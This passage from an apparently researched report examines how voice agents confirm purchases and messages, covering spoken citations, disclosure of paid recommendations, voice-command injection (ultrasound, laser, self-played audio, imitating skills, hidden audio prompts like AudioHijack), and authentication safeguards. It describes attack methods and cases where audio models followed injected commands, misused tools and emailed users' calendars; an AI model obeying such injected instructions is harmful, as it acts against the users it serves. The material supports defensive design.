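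Amazon told NewsGuard that Alexa+ draws on news organisations such as Reuters and the Associated Press, and on more than 200 local newspapers. Blachez and colleagues conclude that access to accurate news can prevent false claims. This is plausible, but Amazon also mentioned other safeguards, and the test didn't separate their effects from those of the news sources. NewsGuard also sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the conclusion. If the conclusion is right, good sources help mainly by making the answer correct, whether or not the agent names them aloud.

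### Alternatives to a spoken citation

An agent could keep ordinary answers short by naming the source only when the user asks. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos suggest a follow-up question such as "Alexa, how do you know that?" Current models can usually answer it. The models Bridgman and Owen tested named the news outlet in 74% to 97% of cases when directly prompted to. But users have to think to ask, and listeners who rate an unsourced answer as highly as a well-sourced one have little reason to. As with the details of an order, the agent should take the source from a record, not from the model's memory.

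Giving two sources would let listeners compare them. In the experiment by González and colleagues, where a sentence of evidence had improved decisions, participants said they would like several sources that agree. Sources that disagree are more informative but harder to present. Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, use the example "Should zoos exist?" A fair answer has to include both sides, but the listener must remember the first while hearing the second. They also cite research showing that people pay more attention to the first and last things a voice system tells them, so the order might favour one side. Their paper describes a planned experiment with about 400 people and doesn't report results.

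Each of their planned passages has fewer than 30 words. At 150 words a minute, reading one passage from each side takes up to 24 seconds. That is reasonable for a question about zoos but long for one about dog food. For a purchase, the second source could be another shop. "Another seller has the same bag for thirty-nine dollars" takes less than four seconds to say and gives the user information the first seller would prefer to leave out.

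The agent could also send a list of sources to the user's phone. The list offers everything a visible citation does, including the chance to return to it later, but it helps only people who look at it. Someone cooking dinner probably won't, and the results in *Not All Transparency Is Equal* suggest that even people already at a screen change their behaviour little when citations are easier to see. A list makes most sense when the user doesn't have to decide immediately, such as when the agent has left an expensive item in the basket.

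### Who chose the dog food, and who paid

When an agent recommends a product, the user needs to know why it chose that product as well as who sells it. "From Hill Road Pets" identifies only the seller. The agent may have suggested this bag because the user had bought it before, because the agent ranked it first in a search, or because Hill Road Pets paid for the suggestion. The company behind the agent may also own the shop. Even in the 2019 audit of news questions, some of Alexa's answers referred to Amazon deals or albums on Amazon's music service.

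Each of these reasons fits into a short sentence:

| Why the agent suggests the bag | What it could say |
|---|---|
| The user bought it before | "This is the bag you bought last time." |
| It came first in a search | "This was the cheapest one that arrives by Thursday." |
| The seller paid | "This is an ad. Hill Road Pets paid us to suggest it." |
| The agent's company owns the shop | "This comes from our own shop." |

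The longest of these takes about five seconds to say. The word "sponsored" would be faster, but a listener could miss it or take it for part of the product's name, and it leaves out who paid. It seems best to mention the payment at the beginning of the recommendation, since listeners tend to notice what comes first and the end should be free for the price and the question. If the agent describes three products and only one is an advertisement, it should say so just before that one.

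The German experiments offer only indirect evidence about how listeners would react. Their less credible sources included commercial websites, and naming such a source made an answer somewhat less believable. Telling people that a seller has paid might have a larger effect, because it gives them a specific reason for doubt, or a smaller one, because shoppers expect sellers to promote their products. People buying food for their own dog also probably care more about the answer than most participants cared about the number of bones in the body.

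The same experiments suggest that listeners won't become suspicious just because an agent gives no reason for its choice. Disclosing a payment could therefore reduce the company's sales, while silence probably wouldn't, so companies are unlikely to disclose payments consistently unless a law or the voice platform requires it. An auditor could check compliance by asking an agent for a few hundred products and comparing its recorded recommendations with the company's advertising records. The agent should also use those records when someone asks "Why this one?", because a language model without access to them could cite the bag's good reviews and omit the payment.

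## Injected commands that also supply the yes

An agent can describe an order accurately, ask a clear question and still take its answer from something other than the user. Security researchers use the term voice-command injection for making a device act on audio that its user did not speak. The Portland message went out only because several errors coincided, but an attacker can deliberately supply both the request and the confirmation.

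A voice-only agent infers from sound both what someone said and that the user said it and meant it. It often bases the second inference on little more than the sound having reached the device. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) points out that voice assistants tend to treat anyone nearby as a legitimate user and rely on walls, windows and locked doors to keep attackers away. That protection fails once an attacker can get a command to the microphone without entering the room.

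A confirmation question doesn't protect against injected commands if the agent accepts the answer through the same microphone. In the earlier example, the chance of a mistaken yes was 10%, but an attacker who knows what the agent will ask may be able to raise it to nearly 100%. If the question is always the same, the attacker doesn't need to hear it.

The attacks differ in how the command arrives, which also affects who answers the question:

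| How the command arrives | What the user might notice | Where the yes comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech from a loudspeaker | The words, if anyone is in earshot | The same recording |
| A signal that people can't hear or recognise | The agent's spoken reply or its lights | A second signal |
| A voice app that imitates the assistant | Slow or odd replies | The user, who thinks the real assistant is asking |
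| Instructions hidden in a recording that a model processes | Possibly nothing until the agent acts | Nobody, if the agent acts without asking |

### Ultrasound and light

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017) sent commands to voice assistants as ultrasound, which people can't hear. A microphone's circuits slightly distort the signals they receive, and this distortion can recreate the spoken command at normal speech frequencies. The filter that removes ultrasound comes later in the circuit, so it lets the recreated command through.

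The researchers tried this on 16 device models and seven speech recognition systems, including those of Apple, Google and Amazon, and succeeded on nearly all of them. The maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres across devices. Noise interfered much more with longer commands. At the noise level of a street, an Apple Watch recognised its wake phrase 90% of the time but a longer command only 30%. If length is the reason, a one-word "yes" should be among the easiest commands to inject.

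Sugawara and colleagues used a laser instead. Microphones respond to changes in the brightness of a light beam as if they were changes in air pressure, so a flickering beam can carry a spoken command. All 17 devices they tested accepted commands this way. Some responded to a laser 110 metres away, the length of the longest corridor available, and one to a laser in a tower 75 metres away, through a closed double-glazed window. The beam needs a clear line of sight, and on some devices the range has a sharp limit. A Google Home Mini recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, including nine of ten requests to buy something, but none at 27 metres.

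An attacker can also play commands through a device's own speaker, and so needs no equipment near the victim. *NUIT*, which Xia, Chen and Xu presented in 2023, plays them at the upper edge of human hearing, and the device's microphone picks them up. According to *Acoustic Cybersecurity* (2023), people don't notice the sound.

The agent's reply is still audible in all these attacks, so a confirmation question could at least warn someone in the room. But Zhang et al. and Sugawara et al. both note that an attacker can turn the volume down first. The owner may then never hear the question.

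Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a simple randomised question before it acts. An attacker on the far side of a closed window couldn't hear the question, and a recording prepared in advance would probably contain the wrong answer. The idea fails if the attacker can listen in, and the researchers didn't test it. On their website, they write that any system that acts on input from such microphones "without additional user confirmation might be vulnerable". But a fixed yes-or-no question would add little, because an attacker can answer it with the same laser.

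### Alexa versus Alexa

*Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) reports the clearest test of a confirmation question. It found that Echo speakers obeyed ordinary spoken commands in audio they were playing themselves. The audio could come from a nearby Bluetooth device or from an internet radio station the user had opened through a malicious skill.

An Echo turns down the audio it is playing when it detects its wake word, so it often missed the end of longer commands in that audio. A second flaw let an attacker keep the volume up, which doubled the recognition rate on average.

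The paper's headline figure, that the Echo carried out 99% of the commands correctly, depends on the second flaw. It also applies only when at least two objects, such as a wall and a lamp, were within a few centimetres of the Echo and reflected the sound back to it. In other positions the average was above 50%. Even with the second flaw and nearby objects, the Echo never dialled a phone number when the command used one of the three synthetic voices compared. The researchers played each command only about 12 times in each position, so the 99% is less precise than it looks.

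They then tried to do specific things, using their own accounts and the second flaw:

| Action | Successful attempts | Did the Echo ask for confirmation? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off smart lights | 14 of 15 | Sometimes |
| Call a phone number | 11 of 15 | Yes |
| Buy something | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Change a calendar | 8 of 9 | Sometimes |

Altogether, 38 of the 44 attempts succeeded (86%). When the Echo asked for confirmation, the same audio supplied the yes, so the question didn't prevent any of the five purchases. In one of them, the Echo misunderstood the request and put a different product in the basket, and the attack bought it. An attentive user might have caught the mistake, but a recorded "yes" plays regardless of what the agent offers. Five attempts are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the safeguard can fail completely.

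The attack's main weakness is that people can hear it. The researchers tested this in three households, where they replaced the family's Echo with their own and told the participants only that they were running usability tests. Everyone in the same room heard the commands, as did two thirds of those in an adjoining room with the door closed. Nobody further away heard them. Once the researchers connected a device, they could also issue commands from outside all three homes, in two cases through two walls. An attacker would therefore want to wait until the occupants were out or asleep.

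Esposito and colleagues also surveyed 18 Echo owners to find out how often ordinary habits would stop the attack. Two thirds never switched off the microphone, and only 6% followed any regular security routine, such as muting it at night. More than half kept the Echo close to other objects, where the attack worked best. Only 27% knew that a green light means a call is in progress. Fifteen of the 18 owners were under 32, and some had taken part in the household tests, so the percentages may not hold for Echo owners in general.

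The researchers reported the flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them "medium" severity. That November the flaws were still unresolved, and Amazon aimed to release fixes in December. The paper doesn't confirm that Amazon released them, and most of its tests used a third-generation Echo Dot, so its success rates shouldn't be applied to current speakers.

### Apps that imitate the assistant

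A malicious voice app can pretend to be the assistant or another app and let the user talk to it, so it doesn't need to inject the user's half of the conversation. Esposito and colleagues review research that describes two versions of this attack. In one, the app's name sounds like a legitimate app's, so the assistant opens the wrong one. In the other, the app pretends to close but keeps listening, and answers the user's next request in the assistant's voice.

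Esposito and colleagues built an app of the second kind and left it running in the three households. It captured all 41 commands people gave and usually replied with an answer it got from the real Alexa. Every participant noticed that the replies were slow and sometimes wrong, but they attributed this to a bug. Only one restarted the device, after noticing a blinking light.

Here the real user says yes, but believes they are answering someone else. A fake assistant could ask "Shall I order your usual dog food?" to get the user to reveal an address or a security code. Checking the speaker's voice wouldn't help, because the voice is the user's. The user needs a way to check who is asking, which is one reason experts wanted official consent requests to sound different from an app's own speech.

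Amazon reviews skills before publishing them, but the code runs on the developer's server, where the developer can change it afterwards without another review.

### Commands underneath the user's own speech

Newer agents based on audio-language models process longer stretches of audio and can do more with it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker adds a second command that overlaps with the user's request. The attacker can't see inside the model and doesn't control what the user says. Some commands were ultrasound, some sounded like noise, and others were audible speech in a dialect or foreign language that the user might not understand.

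Across 11 models with simulated tools, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced, was the most vulnerable at 69%. Ultrasound succeeded in 82% of cases and whispering in only 6%. Another language model helped judge the results, so the percentages may contain some errors.

The least vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, followed 27% of the injected commands, but it also completed only 42% of ordinary requests without an attack. Some of its resistance probably came from being bad at following any instruction. Better hearing and tool use could therefore make an agent both more useful and easier to attack.

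Liu and colleagues also tried the attacks on a commercial phone, with 20 volunteers who didn't know when an attack would occur. The ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. In a separate demonstration, the user asked for the weather and a travel route, and the phone texted the user's live location to someone else.

A confirmation question might work better here than it did for the Echo, because the user is present and expecting a reply, but that depends on the wording. If the agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", the user will probably think the question is about the travel route and say yes, unknowingly approving the attacker's request. Asking "Shall I text your live location to a new number?" would alert the user to the attack. In a crowded place, though, the attacker could still try to answer before the user does.

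### Instructions inside a recording

An attacker can also hide a command in a recording and wait for someone to give the recording to an agent. If a user asks for a summary of a voicemail or a meeting, for example, the model may follow the hidden command. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack of this kind, AudioHijack.

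AudioHijack makes small changes to a recording that sound like a little natural echo. A listener hears no command because the changes act on the model's internal processing instead of spelling out words. The attacker needs access to the model's design and parameters to calculate the changes, and many developers publish both. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask.

The researchers tested 13 openly available models and six kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing requests, spreading false information and misusing tools. They tried each altered recording with 100 user instructions not used to create it. The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control.

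Only three of the 13 models could use tools, so the evidence on consequential actions is limited to them. The attack made these models run web searches, download a file from the attacker and, in the most serious case, read the user's calendar and email its contents to someone else.

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The agents carried out unauthorised tool actions in 58%, 65% and 41% of trials. The researchers had prepared the recordings on related, openly published models and used only those that had worked on these models. Untested recordings would probably succeed less often. The attack also transferred poorly between unrelated models.

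There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers used acoustic measurements, not tests with listeners, to judge how well they had hidden the changes. They also sent the recordings to the models as files and didn't test complete products such as smart speakers, so it isn't clear how well the attack would work if the recordings were played aloud in a room.

The study didn't include a deliberate confirmation step, but Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before it sent the email, which provided a small, unplanned test. The calendar attack succeeded 59% of the time on this model, compared with 95% and 83% on the other two. On simpler attacks that didn't involve email, Voxtral-Mini was as vulnerable as the others, with success rates of 89% to 96%.

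This suggests that asking for confirmation helps when the injected command is in a file, because the attacker can't easily use the file to answer a question that comes later. But the hijacked model decides whether to ask and what to say, and it evidently didn't always ask. As with payments, it would be safer for ordinary software to hold the email until the user confirms it.

### Detecting and blocking injected audio

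The studies tested several defences:

| Defence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look for traces that ultrasound leaves in the recorded speech | Classified all 14 test recordings correctly | Every recording contained the same short phrase |
| Separate overlapping voices and check whether they match | Cut the success of ultrasonic commands from 82% to 34% | Flagged 35% of harmless requests when several people were talking |
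| Warn the model about injected instructions | Cut most kinds of misbehaviour by less than seven percentage points | The model still followed the recording |
| Have the model review its own response | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms | Missed nearly all attacks that only made the model refuse a request or say it couldn't hear |
| Inspect how much the model attends to the recording and to the user | Caught 93% of attacks | Caught only 69% when the attacker adjusted the recording |

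The first row comes from the DolphinAttack study and the second from Liu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested the other three against AudioHijack.

Separating voices had a false alarm rate of 1% or less in traffic or on a bus, but 14% in a cafeteria. For such cases, Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent ask, "Did you ask me to execute...?" They didn't test this, and the attacker might be able to answer that question too. Voice separation may also fail if the attacker plays back the user's own voice.

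Inspecting the model's attention looks much better, but even a good detector is hard to use when attacks are rare. In the test, 98% of its warnings were correct. If half of the test recordings were malicious, that implies a false alarm for about 2% of harmless recordings. If one in 10,000 recordings were malicious in ordinary use, the detector would raise about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught. An agent could respond to each warning with an extra check instead of refusing the request, but this would add to confirmation fatigue.

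Blocking the signal before it reaches the recogniser would avoid this problem. A filter placed ahead of the microphone's amplifier can weaken ultrasonic commands, but *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that commercial microphones are difficult to modify or fit with filters. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes emitting an inaudible signal that disrupts ultrasonic commands but leaves normal speech intact. Sugawara and colleagues suggest defending against lasers by covering the microphone or checking that several microphones receive the same signal. They didn't test either idea, and a wide beam could hit all the microphones at once. *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) studied devices that combine several microphones for this reason.

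Some of these attacks are much easier to fix than others. Shi and colleagues observe that manufacturers often solve software flaws with an update, whereas attacks on the microphone may require other measures. An Echo that obeys its own speaker probably has a software flaw of this kind. Esposito and colleagues suggest that it could check the audio it is about to play and ignore any wake word in it, although they tested no defences.

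### Evidence of real attacks

None of these studies reports a real theft or break-in by voice-command injection. Sugawara and colleagues wrote on their website, probably around 2020, that they had seen no sign of anyone using lasers maliciously. Esposito and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, which found that developers weren't systematically using sound-alike names to capture other apps' users. None of the incidents described earlier involved a known attacker either.

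Attacks may go unnoticed, since injected purchases are as hard to spot in the log as accidental ones. But criminals might not bother, because anything they order through a stranger's Echo is usually delivered to the stranger's house. Ultrasonic and laser attacks also require equipment and a suitable position, and they reach one device at a time.

A greater concern is actions that directly benefit the attacker, such as unlocking a door, sharing someone's location, forwarding private information or paying a new recipient. Attacks hidden in recordings are also easier to scale than laser attacks, since an attacker can send the same file to thousands of people. The lack of known attacks on smart speakers is therefore only weak evidence that agents that can read email and send money are safe.

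## Voice codes, speaker recognition, second devices and cancellation

A spoken yes does not establish whether a person in the room said it (presence), whether that person had the right to agree (entitlement), or whether they knew what they were agreeing to (understanding). An injected yes fails on presence. If Brooke Neitzel said yes to the dollhouse, she was present but not entitled to spend her parents' money. The Portland couple were present and entitled to use their own Echo, but did not know it had asked them anything.

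| Safeguard | Presence | Entitlement | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken code | No, a recording can include the code | Shows only that the speaker knows the code | No |
| Recognised voice | No, a recording or clone may pass | Usually | No |
| Button on the speaker | Yes | No | No |
| Approval on a locked phone | Yes, wherever the phone is | Usually | Only if the user reads the details |
| Limits signed in advance | No | Yes, up to the limits | Of the limits, not of each purchase |
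| Receipt and a chance to cancel | No | No | Lets the user check afterwards |

### Alexa's default settings

According to Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), voice purchasing is on by default and uses the customer's usual payment method and address. Customers can turn it off in the Alexa app. They can instead require a spoken code or accept orders only from voices that Alexa recognises.

Amazon is stricter about kid skills, which are voice apps for children under 13. By default, a parent has to approve each voice purchase from Amazon made through a kid skill, and Amazon requests approval by text message. But the Dallas dollhouse was an ordinary Amazon order, so this default wouldn't have stopped it. The parents would have needed a code, a voice restriction or Amazon Kids on Alexa, a children's mode with voice purchasing turned off.

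The settings may not apply when a customer gives credit card details directly to a skill's developer. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, the restriction to recognised voices also doesn't cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, skills or Amazon Pay transactions. A visitor may therefore still be able to buy a film.

Customers who join Alexa+ get Follow Up Mode, which lets them make another request without repeating the wake word. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* acknowledge that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else for a request. That risk makes a code or another extra check more useful than on older Echos.

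### A code that everyone can hear

Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes the four-digit code as a way to confirm purchases or prevent accidental orders. The code should work well against background talk, and a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it in one try.

The code is much weaker against people who live in the house, because the user says it aloud with every order and a child who overhears it once can use it. Smart locks have the same problem. Wyze, which makes them, says that anyone speaking to a Google Home device can unlock the door with the PIN.

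An agent could ask for two of the code's four digits, chosen at random each time. Someone who had overheard one exchange would then have about a 24% chance of answering the next one correctly, instead of the 100% chance they would have after overhearing the full code. There are six possible pairs, so the agent would repeat the same pair one time in six, and the eavesdropper could sometimes guess the missing digits. But a stranger's chance of guessing correctly would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and an eavesdropper who listened for long enough would still learn the whole code. The user would also have to work out which digit is in which position, sometimes while busy with another task such as cooking.

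### How well devices recognise a voice

Speaker recognition identifies people by their voices, so they don't need to say a secret code. The software converts a recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, then compares it with the stored list for each member of the household. If the closest match scores above a threshold, the software accepts the speaker as that person. Otherwise, it treats the speaker as a guest.

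*Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why it is difficult to identify who is talking to a shared smart speaker. Requests may last only a second or two, and the software has to reject guests whose voices it has never heard. It may also update each profile with new recordings, so if it mistakes a guest for a member of the household, it can add the guest's voice to that member's profile.

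Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more of the right people. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common. *Beyond EER* (2026), a study of software that disguises voices, measured this rate for four recognition systems on unaltered speech and found values between 2.6% and 6.5% on most of the test sets. With 8 kHz audio, the standard for traditional phone calls, two of the systems had error rates of 22% and 30%, while the other two stayed below 8%. Developers therefore have more reason to be careful with voice recognition in automated phone agents than in smart speakers.

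With a 5% error rate, the device is more likely to accept a guest's voice if several people in the household can make purchases. If four people have permission and a guest has a 5% chance of matching each of them, the chance of matching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, assuming the four comparisons are independent. A manufacturer can set a stricter threshold, but then the device will reject its owners more often.

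Speaker recognition also reduces privacy. Amazon deletes a customer's voice ID, the stored model of their voice, if they choose not to save any voice recordings. Customers who want to limit purchases to their own voice must therefore let Amazon save recordings.

### Cloned voices

A speaker-recognition threshold that rejects other people may still accept a clone of the owner's voice. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a research system with cloned voices of 50 Mandarin speakers. The system was set to accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000, the same odds as guessing a four-digit code. It accepted between 43% and 83% of the cloned speech, depending on the software that produced it. The percentages may differ for a commercial smart speaker, but the gap is large enough to show that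 a low error rate for ordinary impostors is no evidence of protection against clones.

Software that detects fake speech helps only if it can detect kinds it wasn't trained on. The best detector in Hong and colleagues' study had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the programs it had trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight other programs. Noise also raised the rate to 16.24%, but training with added noise reduced that to 2.55%. The researchers conclude that a voice check is unlikely to be reliable alone and recommend combining it with other kinds of authentication.

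A spoken code isn't a good choice for the other kind, because a recording of the owner saying the code would contain both the right voice and the right digits. Two checks also give less protection if passing either one is enough. An older guide, Android Central's *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices*, describes an Alexa setting that requires the code only when Alexa doesn't recognise the speaker. This is convenient for the owner, but an impostor could get through either by cloning the owner's voice or by knowing the code, as a child might.

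Speaker recognition still seems worthwhile for small household purchases, where the most likely problem is a child or visitor placing an order. It is too weak to be the only check before an agent unlocks a door or pays someone new.

### Google and Apple devices

Google Assistant can require a password, fingerprint, face or Voice Match (Google's speaker recognition) before a payment. Google's *Set your payment & delivery info* warns that payments need no authentication if the user turns verification off. Voice Match came later than the other options. 9to5Google reported that the existing check sent a prompt to the user's phone, which they approved with a fingerprint or face. With Voice Match, the user doesn't have to pick up the phone, but the approval can come through the same microphone as the request.

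Google is replacing Assistant on its speakers with Gemini for Home. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists features such as home controls, music, calendars and shopping lists, but not purchasing. Nuki, another lock manufacturer, says its customers can't currently lock or unlock doors by voice through Google Home because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation in how it handles the required PIN. This is inconvenient, but safer than unlocking the door without the PIN.

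People can send messages, make calls and check calendars by voice on Apple's HomePod speakers, but Apple doesn't list shopping among these requests. Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini* says that some requests may need authentication, in which case the user gets a notification on their iPhone. If Siri can't identify the speaker, the user can say their name. That is enough for choosing the right music library, but anyone can say a name, so more sensitive requests need the phone.

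### Approval on another device

A phone notification is a second channel, meaning a route other than the current conversation. An attacker who can inject sound into a speaker can't use that sound to unlock the owner's phone. If the phone requires a fingerprint or face scan, the approval is also good evidence that the person approving is entitled to do so. The user can also read the item, price and seller at their own pace, provided these details come from the order itself and not from the agent's description of it.

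But people may approve requests without reading them, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment, so phone approvals will probably work best if they are rare.

Requiring the user to press a button on the speaker would be simpler. A television or a laser cannot press it, and nobody would have a reason to press it after a false activation. A blind user could find it by touch. But a six-year-old could press it, and someone who misheard "fifty" as "fifteen" would still press it. The button would work best combined with a restriction on who can buy and a confirmation question that includes the price.

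### Payments approved in advance

The user can also approve a payment before the conversation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how to do this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

If the user is present, the process works like this:

1. The shop signs a record of the final basket and sends it to the shopping agent.
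2. The agent passes the details to a "Trusted Surface", an interface that displays them to the user.
3. The user approves, and the interface produces the signed mandates.
4. The shop checks that the checkout mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the basket it offered. If the agent has changed the price or the product, the fingerprints don't match and the shop rejects the order.

If the user won't be present, they approve limits instead. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the authentication standards group FIDO Alliance, gives a budget and an approved merchant as examples. A user could authorise the agent to spend up to $50 on dog food from Hill Road Pets before Friday. The agent later signs the purchase with its own digital key, and the shop and the payment company check it against the limits. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish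 the task, and forbids the agent from using one set of limits to approve several different purchases.

AP2 doesn't describe a way to approve purchases by voice. Its user "directly sees" the basket or, for later purchases, sees the limits. A voice agent that runs on a language model can't act as the Trusted Surface either, because the specification requires that to be ordinary, predictable software. A telephone menu with a fixed script might qualify, but it would still need a way to establish who was calling. Kaushik recognises that interfaces for these payments "may be non-standard or invisible" but doesn't propose a spoken form of approval. For now, someone using a speaker would have to approve each purchase on another device or set limits there beforehand.

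Like any spending limit, a mandate can't establish that the user wants a particular order. If a false activation led to a purchase within the limits, every signature would still be valid. The records would help settle a dispute about what the user had approved on the screen, but not about what the agent had said aloud, unless someone had recorded it.

### People who can't easily use a second device

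Many people use a voice agent because a screen is inconvenient or impossible for them, so sending them to a phone can defeat the purpose. Even people who own a phone may object. In *HomePod mini's personal requests authentication issue* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, an owner complains about having to authenticate just to update a shopping list. This is only one complaint, but a shopping list is a poor place to require authentication, because a wrong item does no harm until someone buys it.

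The burden of approving an order by phone depends on the user's situation. A blind person has to find the phone, unlock it and locate the notification, but can then have the screen reader read out the order and replay the price as often as they like. A driver shouldn't do any of this, but most purchases can wait in the basket until the car is parked. Someone without a smartphone can't use phone approval, but the company could call their registered landline instead. This is also a second channel, though a more vulnerable one if the smart speaker's microphone can pick up the call.

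Giving blind users an alternative to confirming on a phone creates a security problem, because an attacker can choose it too. If an agent accepts a spoken code whenever the phone doesn't respond, the whole system is only as secure as the code. The solution is to restrict what the alternative can authorise. A spoken code could be enough for a purchase under $50 from the usual shop, delivered to the usual address, while a payment to a new recipient would always need confirmation on the phone. Blind users would lose some convenience on unusual payments but could still do their ordinary shopping by voice.

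### Cancelling, returning and refunding

A company can also make mistakes easier to reverse. After placing an order through Alexa, a customer can say "Cancel my order", according to Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*. In the UK, Amazon gives buyers about 30 minutes to cancel. In the US, the limit depends on when the item enters shipping, though customers can typically cancel orders from outside sellers within one business day, according to Amazon's *Cancel Items and Orders*. The mother in Dallas tried to cancel immediately and was still too late, so a guaranteed delay before shipping would protect customers better than a cancellation button that may stop working at any time.

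The next option is to return the item, and Amazon says it always offers at least one free way to do so. Digital purchases are normally final, but Amazon refunds accidental ones made through Alexa if the customer asks within seven days. This partly makes up for the voice restriction not covering digital purchases. Food and other goods bought through an outside developer's skill are subject to that developer's return policy.

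All of these remedies require the user to notice the mistake. According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*, HomePod users get a phone notification after the speaker completes a personal request such as sending a message, though they can turn this off. Such notifications are especially useful after a false activation because they reach people who never heard the agent speak.

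### Why a message needs a delay and dog food doesn't

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 orders for dog food and gets 20 of them wrong. It sends a receipt for each order, and customers notice half of the mistakes in time to cancel, which takes one minute per order. They return the other ten orders, which takes ten minutes each. In total, customers spend 110 minutes fixing the mistakes.

Now suppose the agent first asks a ten-second question about every order, and customers catch 18 of the 20 mistakes. The questions take 167 minutes. If customers cancel one of the two remaining orders and return the other, the total is 178 minutes. The question takes more time than it saves. With these assumptions, it would save time only if the agent got more than about 3.4% of the orders wrong.

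The comparison depends on free returns and on customers noticing the mistake, which is likely when a fifteen-kilo bag arrives. A small monthly subscription is much easier to miss, so the agent should still ask before starting one. European law also requires customers to acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay, so a shop there couldn't drop the question entirely.

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 messages, and 20 are addressed to the wrong person or contain something the user never meant to send. If it sends them immediately and then notifies the user, all 20 arrive. The user may be able to apologise or delete the message, but can't make the recipient forget it. Amazon lets users preview or cancel an Alexa Voice Comment, a recorded message to a radio or podcast host, before they send it, but not delete it afterwards.

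The user therefore needs a chance to cancel a message before the agent sends it. If the agent notifies the user's phone and waits five minutes, and users notice half of the mistakes in that time, ten wrong messages go out instead of 20. A spoken question that catches 18 of the mistakes leaves two. Using both would leave one if the two checks fail independently, which is plausible because the notification doesn't rely on the speaker's microphone.

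The delay also makes the 980 correct messages arrive five minutes late. That hardly matters for a thank-you note or a recording for a podcast, but it would make a message such as "I'm outside, can you let me in?" useless. For urgent messages like that, the agent should read back the recipient and the words, wait for a yes and then send the message immediately.
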